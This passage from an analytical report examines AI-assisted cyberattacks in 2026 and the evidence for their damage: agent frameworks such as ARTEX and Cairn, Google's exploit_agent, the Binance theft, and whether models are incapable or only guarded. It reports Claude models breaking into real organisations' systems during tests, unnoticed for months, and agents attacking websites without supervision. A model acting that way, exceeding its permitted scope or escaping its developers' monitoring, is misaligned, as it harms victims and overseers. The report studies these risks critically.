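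Anthropic could only have seen part of the attackers' work, because they also used DeepSeek. A Chinese group that attacked American medical facilities was even harder to monitor because it ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into, according to ITPro. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said it was now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way and have benefited from it. His claim is too broad to check, but it fits the range of groups in these reports better than the idea that GTG-1002 was an exception.

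Google and Anthropic still described the degree of autonomy differently in September. Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, while Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" means that no person prepares the attack, chooses the victims or approves a step. CyberInsider interprets Google's claim more narrowly, to mean that no attacker had automated the whole process from finding a zero-day to using it. Two months later, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google reported an operation that came closer to this, in which agents turned newly published patches into working attacks and launched them with no human involved.

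## October to December 2026: attacks confirmed by governments

Until September 2026, most of the evidence came from companies that sell AI models or security services. In November, authorities in Switzerland, the European Union and the United States issued their own warnings. These authorities have no model to promote, so they have less reason to exaggerate what AI can do. But they published much less than Anthropic had about which parts of an attack the AI carried out.

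### Switzerland's five cases

On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (not the British body of the same name) announced the country's first confirmed cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors had reported attacks over the previous few days. The attackers had used attack frameworks with AI agents. The centre wrote that the agents had got into the victim's systems in every case it knew of.

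Two days later the centre counted five attacks, four of them successful. In *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, Constantin (2026) reports that the centre's director, Florian Schütz, gave the figures in an interview with the public broadcaster SRF. Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, and the attackers got into two of those three. SRF did not say why the count had changed. The centre most likely learned of the failed attack after it wrote the first notice, though it may instead have reclassified a case.

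Four of the five attacks succeeded, but this is weak evidence of how often such attacks work, because an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. In one mass campaign that autumn, agents got into about 8% of the websites they attacked. At that rate, four successes would take about 48 attempts, nearly all of them unreported.

Schütz said there had been no major outages. The centre did not name the victims or the attackers, and it is unclear what kind of infrastructure was involved. CNA, citing SRF, reports that the targets included electricity, water and telecommunications providers, but Constantin's account of the same broadcast mentions these only as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure. A break-in at a power company may also reach only its office computers.

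According to the Swiss centre, such agents use default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities. They work much faster than a person and switch to another known method when a defence stops them. The centre told companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. That would stop many of these attacks, but few organisations are likely to manage it. According to Coates, the median time to fix devices at the edge of a network is 32 days.

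### The break-in at the European Commission

The European Commission detected an intrusion into its systems on 22 October. It told the public on 19 November, after Politico reported the attack. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" and said the attackers had misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool, but an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX, a free attack framework.

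Regnier did not say how the attackers got in, which steps the agents carried out or what people did. The confirmation is good evidence that the attackers used an AI tool, but it does not indicate whether they needed one.

The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports about ten days of disruption, mainly to internal tools for pay, leave and medical expenses. The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution, which caused at least part of the disruption. Regnier knew of no ransom demand. He said on 19 November that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which leaves open whether the attackers took data about some of them.

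Four days later the Commission confirmed a theft. IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026) reports that the attackers took names and email addresses from EU Academy, an online learning platform. The people affected were outside the EU institutions, and the Commission did not yet know how many there were. Regnier declined to say whether the attackers were still in the network. EU Academy is closed until 14 January 2027 while the Commission rebuilds it, but Regnier did not say whether the attack was the reason. The harm confirmed so far is well short of serious on the scale used in this report.

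On 12 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Iran had used "a Chinese model" in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he gave no evidence for the link to a Chinese model and that Chinese state media denied it. According to The Brussels Times, the attacks affected hundreds of supermarkets in October. Dozens of Belgian shops had similar failures in November, but nobody has established the cause. If Bessent is right, AI helped disrupt food sales, but his word alone is very weak evidence.

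### ARTEX, an attack framework anyone could download

A Chinese security engineer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator only has to type a goal in plain language. ARTEX relies on outside models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The engineer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then users had made more than 12,000 copies of the project.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models to be the most common in installations that attackers controlled. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI can do little about attackers who choose such a model.

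By early November researchers had counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. The Swiss centre also found that the number of reachable attack agents of this kind had almost doubled since October. These figures are decent evidence that the tools are spreading but weak evidence of criminal use, since security testers use them too.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four known cases:

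| Attacker | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | more than 2,250 customer environments, through the backup service of the software company ConnectWise | at least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | more than 200 organisations in 14 countries | at least 9 compromised |
| a South Korean gang | more than 90 organisations | about 8.2 million records stolen; seven suspects arrested |
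| a Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | three South Korean banks | data of about 67,000 people exposed |

The first two groups are known to have got into at least about 7% and 4.5% of their targets. In the ConnectWise case, IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the attackers only tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers, using stolen application identities. Some accounts make the case look far worse, including Infosecurity Magazine's, which said it had "enabled access" to that many. An ordinary script can also try that many sign-ins. The hard part was probably getting into ConnectWise, and the published accounts don't describe what ARTEX contributed to that.

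The gang's theft of 8.2 million records was serious. iAfrica reports that the gang mostly used ARTEX, but it doesn't say how skilled the suspects were or what they had managed before. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. That is plausible, given how little the operator has to do, but two of the four cases involve established espionage groups, and none clearly involves a beginner.

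The FBI also reported that some intrusions, presumably among the fastest, went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, so defenders who watch their networks around the clock have a chance to notice it.

Amazon set up decoy systems for attackers to find. Between 3 October and 5 November, the decoys recorded agents, probably running on ARTEX, searching for keys to commercial AI models. The attackers used stolen keys to pay for more searching. Amazon could not confirm the agents' reports of what they had achieved on other systems.

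### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

The best-documented campaign of the autumn used another free framework, Cairn, which its author describes as a general problem-solving system not designed for hacking. In October Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn installations that attackers had left open to the internet, which let him watch their agents at work. Reuters independently reviewed the activity of the most prolific attacker. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries the Reuters report.

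From 25 September this attacker used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into the sites of more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. Fagerland had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision, but concluded from this campaign that they no longer did.

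He estimated that the model use had cost roughly $5,000:

cost per breach ≈ $5,000 / 100 = $50

If the total was $5,000, each of the more than 100 breaches cost less than $50 on average, including the cost of failed attempts. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian-language account of the case, gives NorForge's average of about $5 per task, successful or not, and a success rate of about 10% across the groups it studied. Those figures also work out to about $50 per successful task. At $250 an hour, $50 would buy 12 minutes of a human specialist's time.

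But the $50 leaves out the attacker's time, the servers, and the work of turning access into money, so it is not the full price of a profitable break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* also points out that the figure is an estimate from the models' activity rather than a bill.

Some of the events called breaches were also rather minor. The agents' task was to run code on a website and leave a way back in, which is much less than taking over a company's internal network. SharkNinja, a maker of household appliances, said the attacker had reached a separate site that held only product-support information. The engine maker Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a supplier's website. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took from any of the victims.

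The figure also excludes the victims' costs. If each of 100 companies spent a hypothetical $10,000 on investigation and repair, the total would be $1 million, or 200 times what the attacker spent on models. A campaign can therefore do considerable damage even if the attacker earns nothing.

The attacker gained mostly scale from the agents, which were not especially fast. Successful break-ins took around 23 hours each, and a skilled person might have broken into some of these sites more quickly. But if failed attempts took as long, 1,200 attempts would add up to 27,600 hours of work. That is about 55 agent runs going at once, day and night, for three weeks, which one person could not have matched.

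When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had used the flaw to run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades, said solutions like that were not easy to find. An ordinary scanner would probably have stopped at the first failure.

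The installation's records suggest that the attacker ran Anthropic's Claude Code program with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from another company. If so, Anthropic could have seen much less of this attack than it saw of GTG-1002. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that attackers can turn to open models that are similarly capable and cheaper, though harder to set up.

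Attackers with stolen access don't pay even the $5,000 that the Cairn campaign's model use is estimated to have cost. Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, investigated several cases in 2026 in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI models. The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. The intruders' use of AI cost these victims money whether or not the intruders went on to attack anyone else.

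### Google's automated exploit system

In mid-November Google reported that it had for the first time found attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities with no human involved. The evidence came from an exposed server that ran a framework called exploit_agent. When the maker of a popular web application publishes a patch, the framework compares the old code with the new, identifies the flaw that was fixed, writes an exploit and launches it.

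The flaws are therefore not zero-days, and the targets are organisations that have not yet installed the patch. Carlini and colleagues showed in the spring that a model could write exploits from published fixes, and exploit_agent applies the same idea to live websites.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to a website. According to Help Net Security, traces of the victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, and comments in the settings were in Russian. One comment referred to an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system.

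This is good evidence that the operator attacked real organisations, but weaker evidence that the automated exploits worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* observes that Google does not name the victims, say how many there were or link the stolen data to any exploit the framework wrote. The operator could have taken the data with guessed passwords. However, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that the attacker had automated the process "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". She may have been relying on evidence that Google has not published.

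### Whether this was the "first fully autonomous cyberattack"

TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) overstates Google's claim in its headline. The claim covers two stages, finding a flaw and exploiting it. A person had to set up the framework and connect it to its models, and presumably chose what kind of site to attack. Google found scripts for the later stages on the server but does not report that agents used them without help.

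A year earlier, BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) had used similar words about GTG-1002, whose operators approved each break-in. Claude did more of the attack in that campaign than Google has shown exploit_agent doing, since it also moved through networks and sorted stolen data. However, exploit_agent doesn't need anyone's approval to launch an exploit.

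The word "first" is also doubtful. According to Fagerland, the Cairn attacker's agents had been breaking into websites from start to finish without help since 25 September. Google claims only that exploit_agent was the first case it had identified. That is still a change in Google's findings, because in September the company had "not yet observed" fully autonomous systems in use against real targets. The November case is more accurately described as an attack in which no person took part between the release of a patch and the attempt to exploit the flaw it fixed.

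Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier, but for now they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. They also produce many failures. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits generated by AI appeared online. They did not work, but defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

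### Faster attacks and more zero-days

In August 2026 attackers exploited two new flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that security researchers had built working exploits within a day of the flaws' announcement. A campaign against hundreds of organisations began four days after the announcement. Google thinks the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and draw up a list of targets.

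Four days is hardly faster than the median of five in Coates's figures, which predate most of these tools. The attacker's speed after getting in was more unusual. They had administrator control of one network within minutes of gaining a foothold. That leaves defenders almost no time to respond, though we can't tell from one case how typical this is.

Google also counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August 2026 alone. That is an increase of about 38%, but much of it may come from August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the total was 88, and the other seven months averaged 9.4, only about 18% more than in 2025. The August spike could be the start of a trend or the work of a few busy groups.

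The counts don't show who found the flaws or whether AI helped. Attackers may be using models to find zero-days, as Google believed one group of criminals had done in May. Investigators may also have become better at noticing such attacks, and the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities nearly doubled between January and August. The counts are therefore weak evidence that AI has made attackers more capable.

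Zero-days also seem to have mattered little in most of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. Google wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched systems as typical ways in, and the Swiss centre similarly described default passwords and known flaws. An organisation can protect itself against most of these attacks with measures that security specialists have recommended for years, but it now has to apply them to every exposed system, including the forgotten supplier portals and old services that the FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding.

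## How much damage can be traced to AI

The number of break-ins is a poor measure of damage, because a backdoor in a product-support website counts as much as control of a company's whole network. Financial losses are harder to find, because yearly cybercrime totals mostly don't record whether attackers used AI, and reports on AI-assisted campaigns seldom include what the victims lost.

### The FBI's figure for AI-related fraud

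The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints about online crime, mostly from Americans. For 2025 it reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. For the first time, it also gave a separate count of complaints that mention AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that there were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average complaint that mentioned AI involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Many of these complaints concern investment scams, which are an expensive kind of fraud, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster takes. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, compared with $8.6 billion, or 41%, of all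 losses.

The AI figure is also small compared with the growth in total losses, which was about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the $893 million would have been lost without AI, it would explain only about a fifth of that growth. Most of the growth came from an increase in complaints. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, so the average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%.

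The FBI thinks its figure for AI-related losses may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor". It probably is too low for losses in which AI played some part, since victims often can't tell that a model wrote a message or generated a voice. But it could be too high for losses that AI caused, because it includes the whole loss whenever a victim mentions AI, even if the same fraud would have worked without it.

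The $893 million figure also has little to do with intrusion campaigns. The FBI counts it as part of fraud losses, which exceeded $17.7 billion in 2025. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the loss would probably appear elsewhere in the statistics, and only if the company filed a complaint. Most known campaigns that used agents took place in 2026, which this report doesn't cover.

### What the breach reports record

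The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. About 31% of them began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

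The share of breaches that begin with an exploit would probably rise if AI helped attackers write exploits faster, but it would also rise if other kinds of breach became less common. Suppose that 25 of 100 breaches begin with an exploit, and that better login security then prevents 20 of the other 75. The share rises from 25% to 31%, even though the number of breaches that begin with an exploit is still 25.

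Verizon's findings about AI come from a different set of records, which Anthropic supplied, on attackers it had banned. Guru and colleagues later published a longer analysis of such accounts. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, reports that fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware development involved techniques with few earlier examples. Phishing made up 44% of the methods of gaining access for which attackers sought AI's help. These figures are further evidence that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods, but they aren't independent of Anthropic's own reports.

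Verizon's breach data and Anthropic's data on banned users can't be combined to calculate AI's share of breaches, because Verizon's don't show which attackers used AI and Anthropic's don't show which of the banned users succeeded.

Ransom payments are just as hard to interpret. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, cites Verizon's finding that a smaller share of ransomware victims now pay, but argues that this doesn't mean ransomware is weakening, since criminals can sell the stolen data instead. Falling payments could also hide a rise in successful attacks caused by AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raises the number of successful attacks by 30% while the share of victims who pay drops from 40% to 30%. If the average ransom stays the same, total payments fall by 2.5%, although 30% more organisations have to repair their systems.

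IBM's yearly study comes closest to measuring a victim's full cost. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the study covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The largest breach in the sample exposed 115,380 records, so the study leaves out thefts on the scale of the South Korean gang's, which took 8.2 million records. It also ended before the autumn campaigns of 2026.

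### Why an AI effect may be hidden

Even a company that investigates a break-in carefully may never find out whether an AI agent chose the intruder's commands, unless the attacker leaves a server exposed or an AI developer has the logs.

The totals also vary too much from year to year to isolate AI's effect. A 5% effect on the FBI's total would be about $1 billion, but it would be impossible to detect when the total grew by 26% in one year for many reasons. Cryptocurrency thefts vary even more. By early October 2025, analysts had linked North Korea to more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year, most of it in a single theft.

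Defenders also use AI. If their tools prevent about as much damage as attackers' tools add, total damage stays flat. That would be good for the public, but we could infer very little from it about how dangerous the attackers' tools were.

For these reasons, the lack of a visible AI effect is only weak evidence that there is none. It does rule out very large effects. If AI had tripled losses from online crime in 2025, the FBI's total would have shown it. But suppose, as in the earlier example, that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and that this is 26% more than the year before. If AI had caused all of that growth, it would have added about $100 billion. There is no good reason to think it did, but the totals can't rule out an effect of tens of billions.

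### Two misleading percentages

Some widely repeated figures are presented as direct measures of AI's share of breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, titled its summary of Verizon's study *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks in 31% of Recent Data Breaches* (2026). The 31% is the share of breaches that began with an exploit, whether or not the attacker used AI, and the title combines it with a separate finding about AI.

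A better-known figure came from a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, which tied about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Beaumont, who had also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, objected that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group was using AI. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn.

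The figure counted every attack by groups that supposedly used AI, whether or not AI played a part in the attack, so better evidence about the groups would not have fixed it. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot to translate one ransom note, this method counts all 100. Hultquist said in 2026 that it was safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way. If he is right, the same method would now give a figure of 100%, and it would still not measure how many attacks would have failed without AI.

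### Comparison with major attacks made without AI

In 2017, before today's language models existed, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers, causing more than $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. In 2024, ransomware criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, with no known use of AI. Pharmacies and hospitals had trouble getting paid for weeks, and the criminals took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth, the company's owner, put its own costs from the attack at about $3 billion for that year.

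Few of the documented AI cases include a monetary figure. GTG-2002's ransom demands would have totaled at most about $8.5 million at the usual rates, around 1/350 of UnitedHealth's costs from the Change Healthcare attack. The South Korean gang's 8.2 million records equal about 4% of the number of people affected by that attack. No confirmed AI-assisted attack has caused an outage as serious as Change Healthcare's. The refrigeration failure in French supermarkets would come closest, but the evidence that AI was involved is very weak.

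A rough total is possible for the campaigns with a published number of break-ins. Those at ConnectWise's customers, the websites in the Cairn campaign, GTG-2002's 17 targets and a few smaller cases add up to about 300 organisations. At IBM's average of about $6 million each, they would have lost

300 × $6 million = $1.8 billion

This estimate is probably much too high for these 300, because many lost little. But it leaves out undiscovered attacks and the ShinyHunters affiliates' thefts, which exposed data belonging to thousands of companies. If 5,000 companies each spent a hypothetical $100,000 on lawyers and investigators, that would add $500 million.

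Damage from known AI-assisted intrusions, apart from the Binance theft, could plausibly range from the low hundreds of millions of dollars to a few billion. That is serious harm, comparable in the upper part of the range to the Change Healthcare attack, but still very far from catastrophic. Causing $200 billion of damage would take more than 33,000 breaches at $6 million each, more than all the confirmed breaches in Verizon's study. The estimated range is also for total losses, and AI may have added only a fraction of them.

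### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI held North Korea responsible in an alert on 31 October, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The alert named TraderTraitor, the FBI's label for the North Korean hackers that its *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed for a theft from another exchange. North Korea denies any role.

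Binance published its own account on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes how the attack developed over nearly five months:

- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the software that stores and transfers cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
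- In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code during a fake recruitment process.
- On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the transfers.

Sabin (2026) reports in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* that the attackers moved roughly $6.3 billion in about 20 minutes. According to Binance, the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Both accounts can be true if the attackers moved most of the money at the start.

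AI comes up twice in this story. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the engineer in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, so AI was the bait. Binance also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, but neither Greig nor Reuters explains what this tooling was or did.

Perhaps the tool was an agent with access to colleagues' computers, and the attackers instructed it to break into them. In that case a model did part of the attack. Or the attackers may have altered the tool to install malware on the computers of anyone who used it, as they could have done with any program the staff trusted. Greig writes that the September break-in let the attackers replace legitimate tools with malicious ones, which fits the second explanation better. If that is what happened, the AI tool only gave the attackers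 a way in, and the model's capability made no difference.

The attackers might well have succeeded without any AI. Greig finds that their tactics resemble those in dozens of other North Korean attacks over the past five years. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that the Bybit thieves got in through a free software product that the exchange used to protect deposits. The same article quotes Eswar Prasad, a Cornell University economist, who says AI is "turbocharging" hackers' ability to find and exploit subtle flaws in the crypto ecosystem. That may be true in general, but the published accounts of the Binance theft describe deceived employees and stolen credentials and don't mention a flaw found with AI.

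The laundering is also poor evidence of AI use. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, saw thousands of transactions in a short period and concluded that the thieves were using automation. Greig cites another tracing firm, Elliptic, which counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets. An ordinary script can move money between wallets at that rate.

AI might have helped more in a part of the campaign that left no trace at Binance. The company says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, many of them also based on fake jobs or tampered software. Google had found as early as January 2025 that North Korean groups were using Gemini to research jobs and draft cover letters. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a theft like this one. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

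1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one successful break-in is about 44% with 58 attempts and about 69% with twice as many. If AI had let the group double its attempts, it would have raised that chance by about 25 percentage points and the expected loss by roughly $1.6 billion, even if it played no part in the final break-in. There is no evidence that this happened, but it shows how much AI could add to expected losses in a case where investigators find no sign of it.

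The amount stolen is fairly certain, but Binance's final loss is not. On 12 November, Binance said it had replaced everything its customers lost and had committed more than $6.34 billion of its own funds, according to The Korea Times' *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered* (2026). About $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen, and if Binance recovers all of that, it will have lost about $3.5 billion. Elliptic's estimate of the theft is slightly higher, at $6.43 billion, according to VOA's *Elliptic analytics say North Korea launders stolen Binance funds*.

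On either measure, the theft did more damage than the attack on Change Healthcare did to UnitedHealth, and less than NotPetya. It probably also did more damage than all the other AI-linked intrusions described here combined, so any total for AI's damage depends mostly on whether it includes Binance. On the present evidence it should not, because the public so far has only Binance's account, and a company that has lost $6.3 billion has a reason to describe the attack as sophisticated. Binance has hired a security firm to check its findings, and that review could establish what the AI tool did.

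### A model of the added harm

Loss records can't isolate AI's contribution to the damage, so the alternative is to estimate it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried this in a study by Murray and colleagues, which multiplies four factors, including the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack.

For each of their nine scenarios, the researchers started with estimates for a world without AI. They measured a model's capability by its results on hacking tests. Experts, or language models standing in for them, then judged how an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty would change each factor in the estimates. They gave each answer as a range because nobody knows the exact values. A computer repeatedly drew a value from every range and multiplied the values together, producing a spread of possible losses.

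The spread is wide because errors multiply. Suppose there are four factors, and that the true value of each probably lies within a factor of two of the estimate. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of

2^√4 = 4

An estimate of $1 million a year would then mean between $250,000 and $4 million. If all four estimates were too low by a factor of two, the true figure would be $16 million. The tenfold gaps between the study's human experts and its language models were similar in size.

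The ratio between losses with and without AI is more reliable than either loss in dollars, because an error in the starting figure cancels out. If AI multiplies the number of attempts by 1.3 and the success rate by 1.2, losses rise by 56%, whether they were $1 million or $10 million before. So the finding that expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios is somewhat better supported than any of the dollar amounts, though it still depends on the judgments about uplift.

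The hacking tests are another weak point. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the score and the estimated risk can't rise much further, even if the next model is much more dangerous. The estimates also describe the AI of late 2025, and the same method would probably give a higher figure for the far more capable models that completed AISI's simulated attacks in 2026.

Loss data from a narrower group could test such a model better than national totals can. An insurer with thousands of small firms as clients would almost certainly notice a 56% rise in ransomware claims, although it would still have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI. It could compare the losses of clients whose investigators had found traces of an attack framework with those of clients attacked in other ways.

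## How the judgment of harmlessness has held up

No model in use is known to have caused a catastrophe, so that part of the mid-2025 judgment still holds. But the judgment was also that the models of the time could not cause one. It combined four claims: the models lacked the skill, few people used them for attacks, developers caught misuse in time, and the damage stayed limited. The first three are reasons to expect the fourth, so if damage stays limited after they have weakened, something else must be limiting it.

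### The four claims

The first claim is now false for ordinary break-ins, since agents have broken into companies' websites without supervision. It was apparently false earlier than anyone knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The earliest happened in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still gave Opus 4.6's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason to think it could not undermine Anthropic's tests of it. That may well have been right even though the model could break into real systems, because deceiving a team of researchers is harder than entering a weak network.

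The judgment of harmlessness probably still holds for catastrophic attacks, but the evidence for it has weakened. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in August that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic was apparently writing about AI research rather than hacking, but AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks.

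The second claim, that few people use models for attacks, is probably true as a share of all users. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were selected from a year of activity on a very widely used service. But a few attackers can have many victims. More than 260 of the roughly 300 organisations in the campaigns with published figures were victims of two attackers, the one who used Cairn and the group that targeted ConnectWise's customers.

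In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best objection to his fears about biological weapons was the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors actually try to do. He still called that gap "very flimsy protection", and it offers even less protection against cybercrime. Amodei thinks that people with the skill to release a plague rarely want to, whereas a skilled hacker can make a good living from extortion. Motive may still give some protection against a catastrophic cyberattack, since an extortionist needs victims who can pay, but a state at war has less reason to hold back, as NotPetya showed.

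Developers catch misuse, but often too late to protect the first victims. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002, while some attackers now need only hours to go from first access to bulk data theft.

Anthropic was even slower to notice the break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began reviewing its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Its search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic therefore did not notice the January break-in for about seven months, although it had a record of it.

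Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (2%) that an automatic filter passed on, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is decent evidence that such break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would notice the next one promptly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice a misbehaving model when it had missed these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

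The fourth claim has held up best. The known damage from AI-assisted intrusions, leaving out the Binance theft, is at most a few billion dollars. Several things may explain this: most attackers wanted money or information rather than destruction, some victims had good defences, and the models may lack the skill to do great damage to many well-protected organisations at once. Only that lack of skill would make the models themselves harmless.

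### Incapable, guarded or withheld

A model may be safe because it could not do great harm even with every safeguard removed, or only because its developer trains it to refuse, monitors its users or keeps it off the market. The two kinds of safety look the same until something goes wrong. Only the first holds if a criminal steals access to the model or gets around its rules.

Developers have moved from claiming that their models are incapable of serious harm to relying on safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. Amodei (2026) wrote in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This implies that the system has the underlying ability.

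If so, the least careful developer matters most, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards effective for a year. If the chances are independent, all five succeed with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. The figures are invented, and real failures differ in how much they let through. But a developer that releases a model's weights gives up monitoring altogether, and the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only months.

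Amodei wrote in January that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons made up close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worried that competitors would drop theirs to save money. Anthropic also acknowledged in its February report that others could train models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, and end up with similar abilities but weaker safeguards.

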